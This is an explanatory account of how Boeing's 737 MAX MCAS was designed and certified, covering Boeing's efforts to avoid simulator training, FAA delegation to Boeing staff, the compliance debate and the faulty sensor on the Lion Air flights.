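Teal was responsible for the aircraft's requirements, design, testing and certification, but its engineers reported to the heads of their own specialties. He said that "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me". This arrangement may explain how a finding could stay in engineering documents for years without reaching the person who approved the design.

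Teal played down the test result, saying he had always known that a runaway stabilizer would be catastrophic if the pilots did not intervene. The Committee rightly replied that this missed the point. Everyone involved knew that the pilots had to intervene, but the test was evidence that a skilled pilot might not do so in time.

### Boeing's defense and the NTSB's recommendations

Muilenburg told the hearing that the four-second figure was a "longstanding industry assumption", that other manufacturers used such assumptions too, and that they had produced safe airplanes for decades. He also defended the decision to build MCAS as an extension of the Speed Trim System, which had flown safely for about 200 million hours. He said Boeing would have decided differently if it had known then what it knew in 2019.

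The first part of this defense is sound. The NTSB found that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. Boeing concluded in a 2018 presentation that none of the gaps listed there violated the certification process, and the FAA found no noncompliance in a review in early 2019. The record of the Speed Trim System is less persuasive, because MCAS moved the stabilizer faster than that system did and, unlike it, kept moving the stabilizer when the pilot pulled back on the column.

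But accepted practice did not cover everything Boeing had done. FAA rules require a manufacturer's analysis to consider the warnings a crew will receive and the action they must take. The guidance lets a manufacturer assume that the crew will respond correctly, partly on the basis that the manufacturer has designed its controls and warnings to minimize crew errors. Boeing had not studied the combined effect of the alarms from a bad vane, so it had little basis for assuming that pilots would pick the right procedure first.

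In a report published on 19 September 2019, the NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately accounted for how multiple alerts would affect pilots' responses. The crews on the two accident flights and on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight did not respond as Boeing had assumed. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, said there was a gap between the assumptions used to certify the MAX and what these crews had experienced. He added that the report did not analyze the pilots' actions.

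In its report, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It said the agency should require Boeing to reconsider its MAX safety assessments in light of every alert that could accompany an unwanted control movement, and to change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as expected. The FAA should also require the same of manufacturers of other US-certified airliners and notify foreign regulators of the problem. The NTSB also wanted the FAA to set standards for cockpit systems that show pilots which action to take first, and to require their installation. It cited the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, an Airbus, whose crew received a succession of failure messages that did not help them identify the problem quickly.

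In its remaining recommendations, the NTSB called on the FAA to develop better ways of testing assumptions about pilots and require manufacturers to use them. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had already found in 2002 that no method existed for estimating how likely pilots were to make errors with a particular design. The NTSB thought that later research had probably produced better methods, but certification still did not require them. The NTSB (2019) asked the FAA to respond within 90 days.

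## Why Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training

Boeing's safety analysis relied on pilots recognizing an MCAS failure within seconds, a skill they could have practiced in a simulator. But Boeing had decided early in the program that pilots who already flew the 737 NG should need no more than Level B training, meaning lectures or a computer course, to fly the MAX. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that this was a "design objective". He counted it among the requirements his team had to meet, along with those from regulators and customers.

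### What airlines gained

An airline that sends pilots to a simulator pays for the machine and for the pilots' time. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020), Boeing employees advising a sales director noted that Airbus was "throwing money" at airlines willing to switch from the 737 to the A320neo. Boeing could offer a transition course that pilots took on a computer in two hours of their own time, instead of one that took two days. One employee suggested promising "zero dollars in crew salary cost".

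Simulators were also scarce. In January 2020 there were only 34 full-motion MAX simulators in the world. American Airlines had one for its 4,200 737 pilots, and Southwest had three for nearly 10,000. Training every pilot in three-hour sessions, two at a time, would have taken American about 315 days and Southwest about 250, even if the simulators ran 20 hours a day and were used for nothing else. Airlines with both the NG and the MAX wanted pilots to switch between them during a working day, which pilots still waiting for a session could not have done.

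The shortage of MAX simulators was worse when the aircraft was new. Boeing's simulator supplier announced its first delivery of a full MAX simulator in November 2017, six months after the aircraft entered service. Boeing's plan to avoid simulator training may have contributed to the shortage, since airlines that expected to need only a computer course had less reason to order simulators.

### The Southwest contract

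In December 2011 Boeing signed a contract with Southwest, the MAX's first US customer. Boeing agreed to pay the airline $1 million for each MAX it delivered if Southwest's pilots could not, for any reason, fly the NG and the MAX interchangeably. Boeing also agreed to reimburse direct training expenses beyond 10 hours if the FAA required more than 10 hours of training or any time in a simulator.

The Committee concluded that a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing at least $1 million per aircraft. In January 2017, Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191 aircraft:

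- Firm orders only: 200 × $1 million = $200 million
- Firm orders and all options: (200 + 191) × $1 million = $391 million

By October 2019 Southwest had 246 firm orders and 115 options, so payments of $1 million per plane would have totaled $361 million if it had used every option. It is uncertain whether a simulator requirement alone would have triggered these payments, because pilots might have been able to fly both versions of the 737 after the simulator session. The requirement would more clearly have obliged Boeing to reimburse Southwest's training costs.

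The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so the penalty would have taken about 7 or 8 percent of the profit on a Southwest aircraft. But Southwest accounted for less than a tenth of the market for the MAX, and Boeing had promised other customers easy training too. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX program, told the Committee's staff that losing Level B would have delayed the aircraft's entry into service while airlines obtained simulators. He said the "larger impact" would have been compensating the airlines in some way.

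Leverkuhn and Teal both said they had no part in negotiating the Southwest contract and were largely unaware of it. The contract is therefore good evidence of how much Boeing valued Level B, but not of what individual engineers were thinking. The program's target also allowed up to 16 hours of Level B training, six more than Southwest had agreed to pay for.

### The argument that similarity was safer

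Both men also denied that the target was mainly about money. Leverkuhn described a pilot who flies an NG from Houston to Kansas City and then a MAX to Detroit. If the two aircraft look and handle alike, the pilot does not have to keep remembering which one they are flying. Teal called this "a safety conversation" and said the cost of differences training was minor.

This is a good reason to make two versions of an aircraft handle alike, but a weaker one for limiting training on the differences that remain. When MCAS worked, it made the MAX feel more like an NG, but when it failed, it could repeatedly push the nose down in a way no NG pilot had experienced. Mica Endsley, a human-factors specialist and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the Committee that pilots should have practiced with MCAS in simulations, including recovering from its failures.

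Teal also said that a demand for more training would have suggested "that we have failed in meeting our requirements of having a safe airplane". On this view, a simulator requirement was a sign of bad design, which made it hard to treat training as a protection in its own right.

### Synthetic airspeed

The training target affected equipment decisions as early as February 2013, when Boeing employees were discussing synthetic airspeed. An airliner normally measures its speed from the pressure of the air entering small tubes near the nose. A synthetic airspeed system separately estimates speed from other data, including GPS, wind, pitch and angle of attack. Boeing's 787 already had one.

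A 737 technical pilot warned that the system would "drastically alter" the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which includes steps that pilots must memorize. The pilot wrote that making it standard on the MAX would "likely jeopardize the Program directive to maintain Level B training".

Other Boeing staff still wanted synthetic airspeed. In March 2014, an internal document on preventing loss-of-control accidents recommended it for both the NG and the MAX as one of eight proposed design changes. According to the document, a false airspeed reading could set off a stick shaker that the crew could not cancel, and the 737 was the only Boeing model on which pilots could not replace false air data on a display with correct data.

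According to press accounts of a Boeing engineer's internal complaint, employees proposed the system to managers three times, and the managers rejected it because of its cost and possible effect on training. The Seattle Times reported that Teal made the final decision and cited the same reasons. The engineer later told a Senate committee that a manager had said in 2015, "People have to die before Boeing will change things." Leverkuhn said he learned of the proposal only from the press.

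Synthetic airspeed would not by itself have stopped MCAS, but the Committee suggested that it might have given the Lion Air crew another clue that a vane had failed, because the estimate depends partly on angle of attack. This is plausible, but nobody can know whether the crew would have understood the clue in time. The system also had safety benefits unrelated to MCAS, and Boeing's staff were weighing its benefits against the risk of losing Level B.

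### The 2013 plan for describing MCAS

On 4 May 2013, Teal emailed senior colleagues a list of 14 unresolved risks and design choices. One was keeping differences training to "16 hours or less of Level B training". His concerns were the rule on crew alerts and a change to how the autopilot controlled roll, which "the addition of MCAS" had made necessary. In his 2020 interview, Teal said he did not recall MCAS ever being a concern for Level B. His email contradicts that, although his concern in 2013 was a side effect of MCAS on the autopilot, not MCAS pushing the nose down.

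Later that month, a group of employees met to discuss MCAS. According to an entry dated 21 May in Boeing's compliance-tracking database, every new "buzzword" meant costs for Boeing and the airlines because they had to change manuals and training. The recommended action was to look into deleting the name MCAS and covering the function under "revised speed trim".

An email of 7 June summarized the group's decision. If Boeing emphasized that MCAS was a new function, there might be "greater certification and training impact". The group would therefore treat MCAS as an addition to the Speed Trim System and describe it that way outside the company, while still using the name MCAS internally. It would also make sure a presentation to the European regulator, EASA, matched this description. Its author wrote that this would let Boeing keep the name without extra work on training and maintenance manuals.

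The group decided to check the plan with an authorized representative, a Boeing employee permitted to act for the FAA in certification. The representative agreed with it. The Committee found no evidence that this person told the FAA about the plan or the reasons for it. Boeing closed the database entry on 27 June.

Boeing gave the Committee a different account in September 2020. The company's lawyer wrote that the team had recommended keeping the name MCAS and that its manager had agreed. The lawyer also wrote that Boeing employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS by name, and had explicitly called it new.

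Both accounts are partly right. The team rejected the proposal to drop the name, and the Committee accepted that Boeing had disclosed MCAS to the FAA and had sometimes described it as new. But Boeing's reply left out the plan to describe MCAS externally as an addition to Speed Trim, which the representative and apparently the manager had also approved. The 2013 plan was to make MCAS sound less new, which Aviation Week's *Boeing Fought Lion Air On Proposed MAX Simulator Training Requirement* described less precisely as limiting external discussion of MCAS.

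No senior executive attended the meeting, and the description was technically accurate because MCAS was part of the Speed Trim System. The problem was that the group chose this description to avoid prompting regulators to ask for more work. Regulators needed to know how MCAS differed from the older system to judge whether more work was necessary.

### Promising Level B before the FAA had decided

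By September 2013, Mark Forkner, a technical pilot who became the 737's chief technical pilot in 2015, was listing Level B training among the program's "Ground Rules", and Boeing was already telling customers to expect it. In March 2014, a senior employee objected to adding new alerts to the MAX because they might require more training. The employee wrote, "We told all our customers MAX will only require up to Level B training," and warned of "very severe consequences" for the program.

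That same month, Boeing showed Ethiopian Airlines a slide promising that training would be limited to Level B, with a small note that this was "pending 737 MAX certification". In July 2014, Boeing dropped the caveat and announced in a press release that NG pilots "will not require a simulator course to transition to the 737 MAX". The FAA had not agreed to this and would not decide for another two years. An official at Rockwell Collins, a Boeing supplier, was surprised enough by the claim to ask the FAA in April 2015 whether it had some agreement with Boeing.

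The promise also affected how Boeing staff wrote procedures. In July 2014, Forkner advised a colleague working on pilot checklists to choose the option with the least risk to Level B training and to "sell" a trim technique as a basic, intuitive skill. The colleague feared that it was no longer intuitive for younger pilots and those who relied too much on automation. "Probably true," Forkner replied, "but it's the box we're painted into with the Level B training requirements." The emails were about a system that warns of excessive roll, not MCAS, but they show Boeing staff assuming pilot skills they privately doubted.

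The FAA office in Seattle that would set the training level also had doubts. In February 2015, Forkner told Leverkuhn and Teal that the office would not give even a preliminary answer until after tests expected in late 2016. He asked them to intervene, writing that anything above Level B would be "unrecoverable" for early customers because there were too few simulators.

That May, the Seattle office's manager wrote in a memo that six new systems on the MAX might need more than Level B training. The office thought one of them, Direct Lift Control, would require training in a full flight simulator. The manager also complained that Boeing had spent three years arguing that it could not meet the latest certification rules because of their effect on pilot training. MCAS was not among the six. Boeing's description of it may have helped keep it off the list, but MCAS was also much weaker then, before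 Boeing redesigned it.

Forkner prepared to "push back very hard" over the roll-warning system, one of the six. In November 2015, he wrote that failing to get Level B for it would be "a planet-killer for the MAX". The FAA eventually decided that Boeing had resolved the agency's concerns, and provisionally approved Level B on 17 August 2016. It later estimated that pilots could complete the approved course in about two hours, an eighth of Boeing's own maximum.

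Forkner had announced the result to 40 colleagues the day before, with five exclamation marks in the subject line. One colleague asked whether a pilot could be away from the NG for 30 years and still "jump into a MAX". Forkner confirmed that the regulators had set no special requirements for recent experience and required no formal checks. In September, Boeing gave its technical pilots and training developers a Service Excellence Award for their work on the Level B course.

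Teal told the Committee's staff that training above Level B "was never really a concern". His own list of risks and the warning Forkner sent him in 2015 seem to contradict that. Forkner felt pressure to keep Level B. In December 2014 he had written that if Boeing lost it, the blame would fall "squarely on my shoulders".

### Talking airlines out of simulators

The FAA's decision set a minimum, so airlines or foreign regulators could still ask for more training. In March 2017, when a customer asked what it would cost to train its crews, Forkner told a sales director for Africa and the Caribbean to resist any simulator requirement. "Boeing will not allow that to happen," he wrote, and said the company would confront any regulator that tried to require it.

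In June, Lion Air asked about simulator training. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the idea apparently came from a civil aviation regulator, which it took to be Indonesia's. The Seattle Times reported that the request might have come from India's regulator and concerned Lion Air's flights there. Forkner argued that other regulators did not require a simulator. In a message to a colleague, he wrote that the request might be the result of Lion Air's "own stupidity" and that he was trying to "unscrew this now! idiots".

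Beene and Suhartono reported in *Boeing thwarted Lion Air 'idiots' who wanted 737 Max training* that Lion Air had considered simulator training but dropped the idea after Boeing persuaded it that the training was unnecessary. They cited internal messages and people familiar with the matter. Boeing had blacked out the airline's name when the messages became public in January 2020. The House committee then gave Bloomberg News excerpts that named Lion Air (Claims Journal, 2020).

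Forkner was more polite in emails that June to an airline customer whose name Boeing had also removed. He wrote that there was "absolutely no reason" for its pilots to use a MAX simulator. Once the engines were running, he said, the only procedural difference from the NG was that the landing gear handle had no "off" position. He questioned what pilots could gain from a three-hour session. Air Freight News carried another part of the correspondence, in which a Boeing pilot warned that a simulator requirement could "establish a precedent in your region for other Max customers". This suggests Boeing was trying to protect its sales pitch to other airlines as well as persuade this one.

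The evidence does not show that simulator training would have saved Lion Air 610. The airline did not know about MCAS, which Boeing had left out of the pilots' manual, so a three-hour session in 2017 would probably not have included an MCAS failure. It might have helped pilots generally, for instance by giving them practice with runaway trim. A session designed around MCAS could have helped much more, but Boeing would first have had to tell the airline what MCAS could do.

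According to the Committee, Forkner told a colleague in December 2017 that he had made a foreign airline "feel stupid" for trying to require extra training. "I save this company a sick amount of $$$$," he wrote. BloombergQuint's *Boeing Executives Call Indian Aviation Regulator Fools, Stupid* described the exchange as being about India's regulator. An official there responded that India would insist on simulator training and have it done in India "under our eyes".

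The Los Angeles Times (2020) reported that Greg Smith, Boeing's interim chief executive, told employees that the tone and language of the released messages were inappropriate and did not reflect the company. The insults may have been Forkner's own, and a jury later acquitted him of fraud. Leverkuhn and Teal, who did not supervise him, said they had not known about his messages or his efforts to pressure airlines. But Boeing itself had made Level B a goal of the program years earlier, advertised it to customers and given Forkner's team an award for achieving it.

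## How the FAA certified MCAS through Boeing's own staff

Boeing could keep its promise of Level B training only if the FAA accepted its account of how the MAX differed from the NG. Boeing's own employees did much of the checking of the design, with authority from the FAA to approve parts of it. Congress wrote this kind of delegation into law in 1958, and Boeing has used it in some form since the 707.

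### How delegation works

To get an aircraft certified, the manufacturer has to show that the design meets each applicable rule, and the FAA has to find that it does. The FAA can make that finding itself or authorize a qualified outsider to make it. A panel of aviation experts explained the process to the US transportation secretary in the DOT Special Committee's *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020). For a project like the MAX, it works roughly as follows:

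1. Boeing proposes which rules should apply and writes certification plans, which set out how it will show compliance for each part of the design.
2. The FAA reviews the proposals and decides, according to risk, which findings to keep and which to delegate.
3. Boeing's engineers carry out the tests and write the analyses that the plans call for.
4. FAA engineers review the work that the agency has kept. Authorized representatives at Boeing review the rest and make the findings on the FAA's behalf.
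5. The FAA issues the certificate.

The second step depends heavily on the manufacturer telling FAA staff what is new or risky, so that they can decide what to examine themselves.

Boeing employs the authorized representatives and appoints them under FAA guidelines. FAA rules require the company to let them work without undue pressure. An FAA team supervises the delegated organization as a whole and audits it in detail every two years, while the organization supervises its own members.

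The FAA cannot let a manufacturer's representatives approve exemptions, new or unproven technologies, or special conditions, which are extra rules that the FAA writes when a design has novel features its regulations do not cover. A manufacturer is therefore more likely to keep approval of a system with its own staff if it presents the system as an extension of an older one.

Boeing had 1,399 representatives when the Special Committee reported, 1,004 of them in engineering. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the international Joint Authorities Technical Review, counted 45 people in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing. Of these, 24 were engineers, or about one for every 42 of Boeing's engineering representatives. The office had two technical staff for each Boeing program, and some of them had little certification experience.

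Regulators in other countries also delegate, and the panel did not object to the practice. But it was unusual, the panel found, that the FAA had let Boeing's staff accept about 40 percent of the MAX's certification plans from the start, which meant Boeing employees were approving the company's own proposals for proving compliance.

### The two plans that covered MCAS

The FAA originally kept 58 of the MAX's 93 certification plans. By November 2016, there were 91 plans and the FAA had delegated 79 of them, according to a timeline by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020). The House Transportation Committee described this as nearly 90 percent of the FAA's certification tasks, although the figure counts plans, which can differ greatly in size. The Special Committee considered it typical for the FAA to delegate more of a large project as it becomes more comfortable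 with the design.

Two plans covered MCAS, each with its own safety analysis. The House Transportation Committee traced both documents using an NTSB certification specialist's work.

| | Stabilizer plan | Autoflight plan |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Elevator and stabilizer control | Flight control computers, autopilot and autothrottle |
| FAA's original decision | Delegated several documents in April 2015 but kept the safety analysis | Kept the safety analysis |
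| Last version sent to the FAA for approval | Revision F, November 2016 | Revision K, January 2017 |
| FAA's response | Accepted it in December 2016 and delegated approval to Boeing | Rejected it because some information needed correcting, and delegated approval of the corrected version |

The January decision looks especially careless. FAA staff had found errors in a safety analysis, but they let Boeing confirm its own fixes. The FAA certified the aircraft two months later.

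The DOT Special Committee gave a more favorable account of the same events. It stressed that the FAA kept the authority to approve the flight controls, including MCAS, through several years of design review and delegated it only near the end. This is a fair point, since the FAA had plenty of time to question the design before then.

But the documents were out of date. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had based its safety analysis on Revision C of the MCAS requirements, which covered only high speeds. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds in Revision D and certified the aircraft with Revision E, but did not update the analysis for either. An FAA engineer who read the whole analysis in January 2017 would have learned only about the earlier, high-speed version.

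The panel believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. This is plausible, but only if the FAA's engineers had also received current information, because keeping final approval alone would not have been enough.

### Why the FAA did not see the whole system

Because the MAX was a derivative of the 737 NG, Boeing wrote many of its certification documents as revisions of NG documents. This scattered the description of MCAS across several documents. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that FAA technical staff could not have learned from them how MCAS was built, which signals it used or how far it could move the stabilizer. Boeing also did not update the certification plans, or an early version of the safety assessment, to describe the extension of MCAS to low speeds.

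The FAA received only a summary of Boeing's hazard assessment. The details, including important assumptions about pilots, were in the internal coordination sheets. The summary arrived when the FAA was about to authorize its own certification testing. The panel thought that was much too late for the agency to influence the design.

The rules for derivative aircraft left another gap because they focus reviews on changed parts and the areas a change affects. Boeing had kept the NG's angle-of-attack sensors, and MCAS did not alter them, so they counted as unaffected. A review could therefore miss the risk of an old sensor disrupting a new function. The panel recommended that regulators also examine anything that could affect the change.

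The FAA's flight-test staff knew that Boeing had widened the range of MCAS, but Boeing had not pointed out the revisions to the agency's certification engineers, according to the inspector general's findings (Insurance Journal, 2020).

The FAA official who agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual did not know about the redesign either. Boeing's leaders approved it at a meeting that began at 8 a.m. on 30 March 2016. At 11:16 that morning, Forkner emailed the FAA's Seattle office to ask if Boeing could remove references to MCAS from the flight crew manual and training material. According to the House Transportation Committee, Boeing told the FAA that MCAS operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope".

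That description was reasonable for the original design but much less accurate for the version Boeing had just approved. The official agreed to the request, and in January 2017 Forkner asked the FAA to also remove MCAS from the tables listing differences between the NG and the MAX. The Committee could not determine whether Forkner knew about the redesign when he sent the March email.

Muilenburg, the chief executive, later said Boeing had wanted to give pilots the information they needed to fly without burdening them with system details. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that, because of the omission, the FAA board responsible for pilot training was also not fully aware of MCAS and could not properly judge what pilots needed to learn.

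### The missing issue paper

When the FAA and a manufacturer need to settle how a rule applies to an unusual feature, they write an issue paper. It records each side's position and how the manufacturer will show compliance. The two sides must close every paper before the FAA can certify the aircraft. The MAX program produced 88 issue papers, including four on flight control systems and two on software, but none dealt specifically with MCAS.

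The Joint Authorities Technical Review panel thought the FAA would probably have required an issue paper if its technical staff had fully understood MCAS, because the regulations did not cover using the stabilizer to change the feel of the control column. The panel believed an issue paper would probably have revealed "the potential for the stabilizer to overpower the elevator".

To agree on a test of compliance, specialists would have had to ask how far MCAS could move the stabilizer, whether it could do so more than once, and how much elevator the pilot would have left. These questions point directly to the danger both accident crews faced.

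The timing makes the outcome less certain. If Boeing and the FAA had closed the paper before March 2016, it would have described a system limited to 0.6 degrees. Someone would have had to reopen it after the redesign, and Boeing had failed to update other documents. Even so, asking about repeated commands would have been useful for either version.

Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS "new or novel", partly because the Air Force tanker already had a system with that name. The panel disagreed, citing important differences between the two versions. An issue paper would have been the natural place to settle whether MCAS was new or novel, but Boeing's 2013 plan for describing MCAS made one less likely.

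### Boeing's reply

Boeing's lawyer denied in a September 2020 letter that the company had hidden MCAS. In another response to the House Transportation Committee, Boeing said it had told the FAA and foreign regulators "on numerous occasions" that the final design also operated at low speed, and that FAA staff had observed this version in certification flights.

The March 2016 presentation is evidence for this, as it included a plan for FAA pilots to try the redesigned software in a simulator that June and in flight in July. The Committee itself conceded that Boeing "did not hide MCAS from regulators" and that some of Boeing's communications with the FAA had covered the wider operating range.

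The FAA had heard of MCAS. Its own flight-test staff knew about the system's wider operating range and could have told their colleagues, so the agency shares responsibility. But their knowledge does not explain why Boeing left the redesign out of the documents FAA engineers were using to judge the system's safety.

*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a February 2021 report by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that limits in the FAA's guidance and procedures had led to "a significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of the system until after the Lion Air crash.

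### Pressure on the representatives

The authorized representatives were better placed than the FAA to notice what was missing. One of them had asked about MCAS's reliance on a single sensor in December 2015. The House Transportation Committee found that four representatives knew about the slow pilot reaction in the 2012 simulator test and that none told the FAA. Boeing had no specific obligation to share the result.

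Representatives who had doubts about a design also had no easy way to discuss them with the FAA. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, they first had to try to resolve any question inside Boeing's delegated organization. Boeing's guidelines allowed them to contact the FAA directly only on technical matters, to clarify a method of compliance that the agency had already documented. They then had to send the organization a summary of the conversation.

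In a 2016 Boeing survey cited by the House Transportation Committee, 39 percent of representatives said they perceived undue pressure. This does not show that pressure changed any decision on MCAS, but other evidence supports the survey result. The FAA's oversight office interviewed representatives itself, made a formal finding about undue pressure and required Boeing to correct the problem. The Department of Transportation OIG later concluded that the structure of Boeing's delegated organization did not ensure that its staff were independent enough.

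The 2013 plan for describing MCAS is more direct evidence of conflicting loyalties, because the representative who agreed to it had a duty to protect the FAA's interests.

### The exception from the crew-alerting rule

The FAA had excused the MAX from part of the modern rule on cockpit alerts. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had trouble working out which parts still applied because the public certification record did not make this clear.

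The panel's list of the paragraphs that the MAX met leaves out paragraph (d), which requires a manufacturer to minimize the effects of false alerts and provide a way to silence one that interferes with flying. On both accident flights, a false angle-of-attack reading set off the captain's stick shaker. It is uncertain how the FAA would have applied the paragraph to the stick shaker, which also has to be hard to ignore in a real stall, but Boeing did not have to address that problem for the MAX.

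The exception also weakened a second rule, which requires that trained pilots be able to use all the cockpit equipment together safely. The certification record implied that this rule applied to the whole aircraft. The panel found that the FAA had applied it only in part, and that the rule could not fully apply to an aircraft whose alerts did not meet the modern standard. Boeing did not identify MCAS as a system that had to comply, and nobody designed human-factors tests for it.

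This failure differs from the outdated safety documents because the FAA knew the MAX's alerts were old and openly accepted them. It did so without knowing that Boeing would add a function whose safety depended on pilots identifying one problem among several alarms.

### Whether the MAX complied with the rules

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA reviewed how it had certified MCAS. A draft report dated 8 February 2019 acknowledged gaps in the information Boeing had provided but identified no "noncompliances", meaning breaches of certification rules. The FAA never finalized the report. The House Transportation Committee saw the finding as a sign that the rules were weak.

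The finding deserves some caution because it came from the FAA's Boeing oversight office, which had supervised the certification and was therefore reviewing its own work. The FAA's reviewers also found Boeing's documents unclear. They concluded that an independent reader could not have used the safety assessment to understand the full system or its links to other systems. Because the assessment was the main evidence of compliance, it is hard to be confident that the design complied.

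The Joint Authorities Technical Review did not declare the MAX noncompliant either, but it had doubts about several points and asked the FAA to look again. One was a test of whether the aircraft remained controllable when out of trim. Boeing used the stabilizer movement that would build up in three seconds at the pilots' electric trim rate:

- 3 seconds × 0.2 degrees per second = 0.6 degrees

MCAS moved the stabilizer faster. At its rate, the same three seconds would have given a harder test:

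- 3 seconds × 0.27 degrees per second = 0.81 degrees

Even this is less than a third of the 2.5 degrees that a full MCAS command could add.

The panel also questioned a probability calculation. For an MCAS failure with the hazardous grade, which Boeing used for wind-up turns, the required probability was no more than 1 in 10 million. Boeing took credit for the aircraft rarely being in the relevant part of its flight range, which it put at 1 in 1,000. On that basis, MCAS itself could have a failure probability of 1 in 10,000:

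- 1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000

The panel said this was not the standard industry approach. The 1-in-1,000 figure came from flight-test guidance, where it was meant to help choose which handling tests to fly.

The panel also could not rule out that MCAS and related functions amounted to a stall protection or identification system. Accepted guidance did not allow a single failure to trigger such a system by mistake, but a single faulty vane could trigger MCAS.

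These doubts make the draft finding less certain, but they do not prove a breach. If the finding was right, it mainly shows that a manufacturer could meet the rules with an unsafe design. Christopher Hart, who led the panel, similarly wrote to the FAA that complying with every applicable regulation does not necessarily ensure safety.

### The dispute over delegation

Critics accused the FAA of regulatory capture, meaning that it had come to serve the industry it oversees. But in January 2020, the Transportation Department's Special Committee found that Boeing and the FAA had made good-faith efforts to comply. It called the certification system effective and warned against systematically dismantling delegation.

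The DOT Special Committee argued that the FAA could not do all the certification work itself without creating a backlog. The agency's certification service had about 1,340 staff, while some 7,500 people in the private sector held delegated authority. The committee also thought that engineers who work on new technology every day understand it better than regulators, who can lose touch with the industry. Delegating routine work, it said, would let the FAA concentrate on whatever was new or critical to safety.

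The DOT Special Committee also cited the fall in deaths on US airlines, from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. This is strong evidence that the system as a whole worked well, but many other things improved over those years, so it is weak evidence of how much delegation is safe. The argument that delegation frees the FAA to study new technology also holds only if the FAA can tell what is new, which it could not do with MCAS.

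The Special Committee also described its approach as "collaborative, not investigatory", and the transportation secretary had not asked it to evaluate the technical assumptions behind the aircraft. It told reporters that examining Boeing's internal emails was outside its charter, according to MarketBeat's *Group finds aircraft approval process safe despite crashes* (2020). It therefore did not consider some of the most damaging evidence when it concluded that Boeing had acted in good faith.

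House Republicans welcomed the review. Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the transportation committee, said it "clearly dispels the narrative" that the system was broken and had to be completely rebuilt, according to Air Freight News (2020). Peter DeFazio, the committee's Democratic chairman, replied that his investigation had already found "multiple junctures" at which certification had failed, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Certification Needs Tweaks, Not Overhaul, Special Committee Says*. He and Rick Larsen, who chaired the aviation subcommittee, wanted to take away some or all of Boeing's delegated authority.

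The two sides agreed on more than these statements suggest. The Special Committee also wanted better communication between Boeing and the FAA, more realistic assumptions about pilots and closer study of how changes interact. They mainly disagreed over whether Boeing's staff should keep their powers while the FAA made these improvements.

The evidence on MCAS points more to the FAA's dependence on Boeing than to regulatory capture. The FAA kept control of the important safety documents for years, and its Seattle office resisted Boeing on pilot training. FAA engineers seem to have approved MCAS largely because they did not understand it, and they relied on Boeing to tell them what mattered.

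Events after the crashes give more support to the charge that Boeing had captured the FAA. Senate Commerce Committee staff, working under a Republican chairman, Roger Wicker, found that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The FAA, which by then knew what MCAS could do, was running those tests to decide whether the MAX could fly again.

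## The Lion Air flights and the warnings that followed

MCAS is first known to have failed in airline service on two consecutive flights of the same Lion Air 737 MAX, which was less than three months old. On the night of 28 October 2018, the crew stopped MCAS with the cutout switches and landed safely in Jakarta. The next morning, a different crew took off as flight 610 and never identified the problem.

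### How the faulty vane reached the aircraft

The aircraft's previous left angle-of-attack vane had an intermittent break in its wiring. The computers detected the fault, discarded the signal and showed warning flags on the captain's display in place of speed and altitude. Between 26 and 28 October, according to KNKT, engineers in Manado and Denpasar ran self-tests, reset circuit breakers and returned the aircraft to service several times, but the flags kept reappearing. On 28 October an engineer in Denpasar replaced the vane.

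The replacement sensor came from an older 737 at Malindo Air, which had removed it in August 2017. That autumn Xtra Aerospace, a repair shop in Florida, fitted a new vane to the sensor and recalibrated it with an instrument that the manufacturer's manual did not list, although the FAA had accepted it as equivalent. The instrument had a "relative" mode that subtracted a fixed offset from every reading.

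In December 2018, US investigators showed at the shop that a technician who left the instrument in this mode could introduce the same error into both of the sensor's outputs, and the sensor would still pass its final tests. This is the most likely explanation, but nobody could confirm it because searchers never found the sensor in the wreckage.

The engineer in Denpasar could have caught the mistake. The station lacked the recommended test equipment, but the maintenance manual also allowed engineers to move the vane to its highest, middle and lowest positions and check the reading at each. The engineer did not record the readings. Boeing and the NTSB later tried the same check on a sensor with a known error of about 33 degrees. At the middle position, the sensor read −31.9 degrees when it should have been within 5 degrees of zero. The check would almost certainly have exposed the Lion Air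 vane's 21-degree error too.

The engineer gave investigators photographs of the work, but those of the test readings came from a different aircraft. Another photograph, supposedly taken after the replacement, showed a time before the new part had arrived. It is therefore doubtful that the engineer did the check properly. The repair removed the original fault, which the aircraft's computers could detect, but introduced a new one that they could not detect.

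### The flight of 28 October

The captain mentioned the new vane in his briefing. A third pilot, also qualified on the MAX, was traveling in the cockpit's spare seat.

The stick shaker started just after takeoff and continued for the whole flight, about 96 minutes. At about 400 feet the captain saw a warning that the two airspeed readings disagreed. He compared the two pilots' displays, decided that his own was wrong and handed control to the first officer. He then checked both displays against the standby instrument and confirmed that his was wrong.

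As the captain looked down for the checklist handbook, the third pilot told him that the aircraft was diving. The first officer said the column was heavy, and the captain advised him to trim. The captain then noticed that whenever the first officer stopped trimming, the stabilizer moved nose-down again within a few seconds. After the third movement, the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold. The captain decided that this was a runaway stabilizer and cut its power with the cutout switches. A few minutes later he restored the power, but the trimming resumed almost immediately, so he cut the power again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

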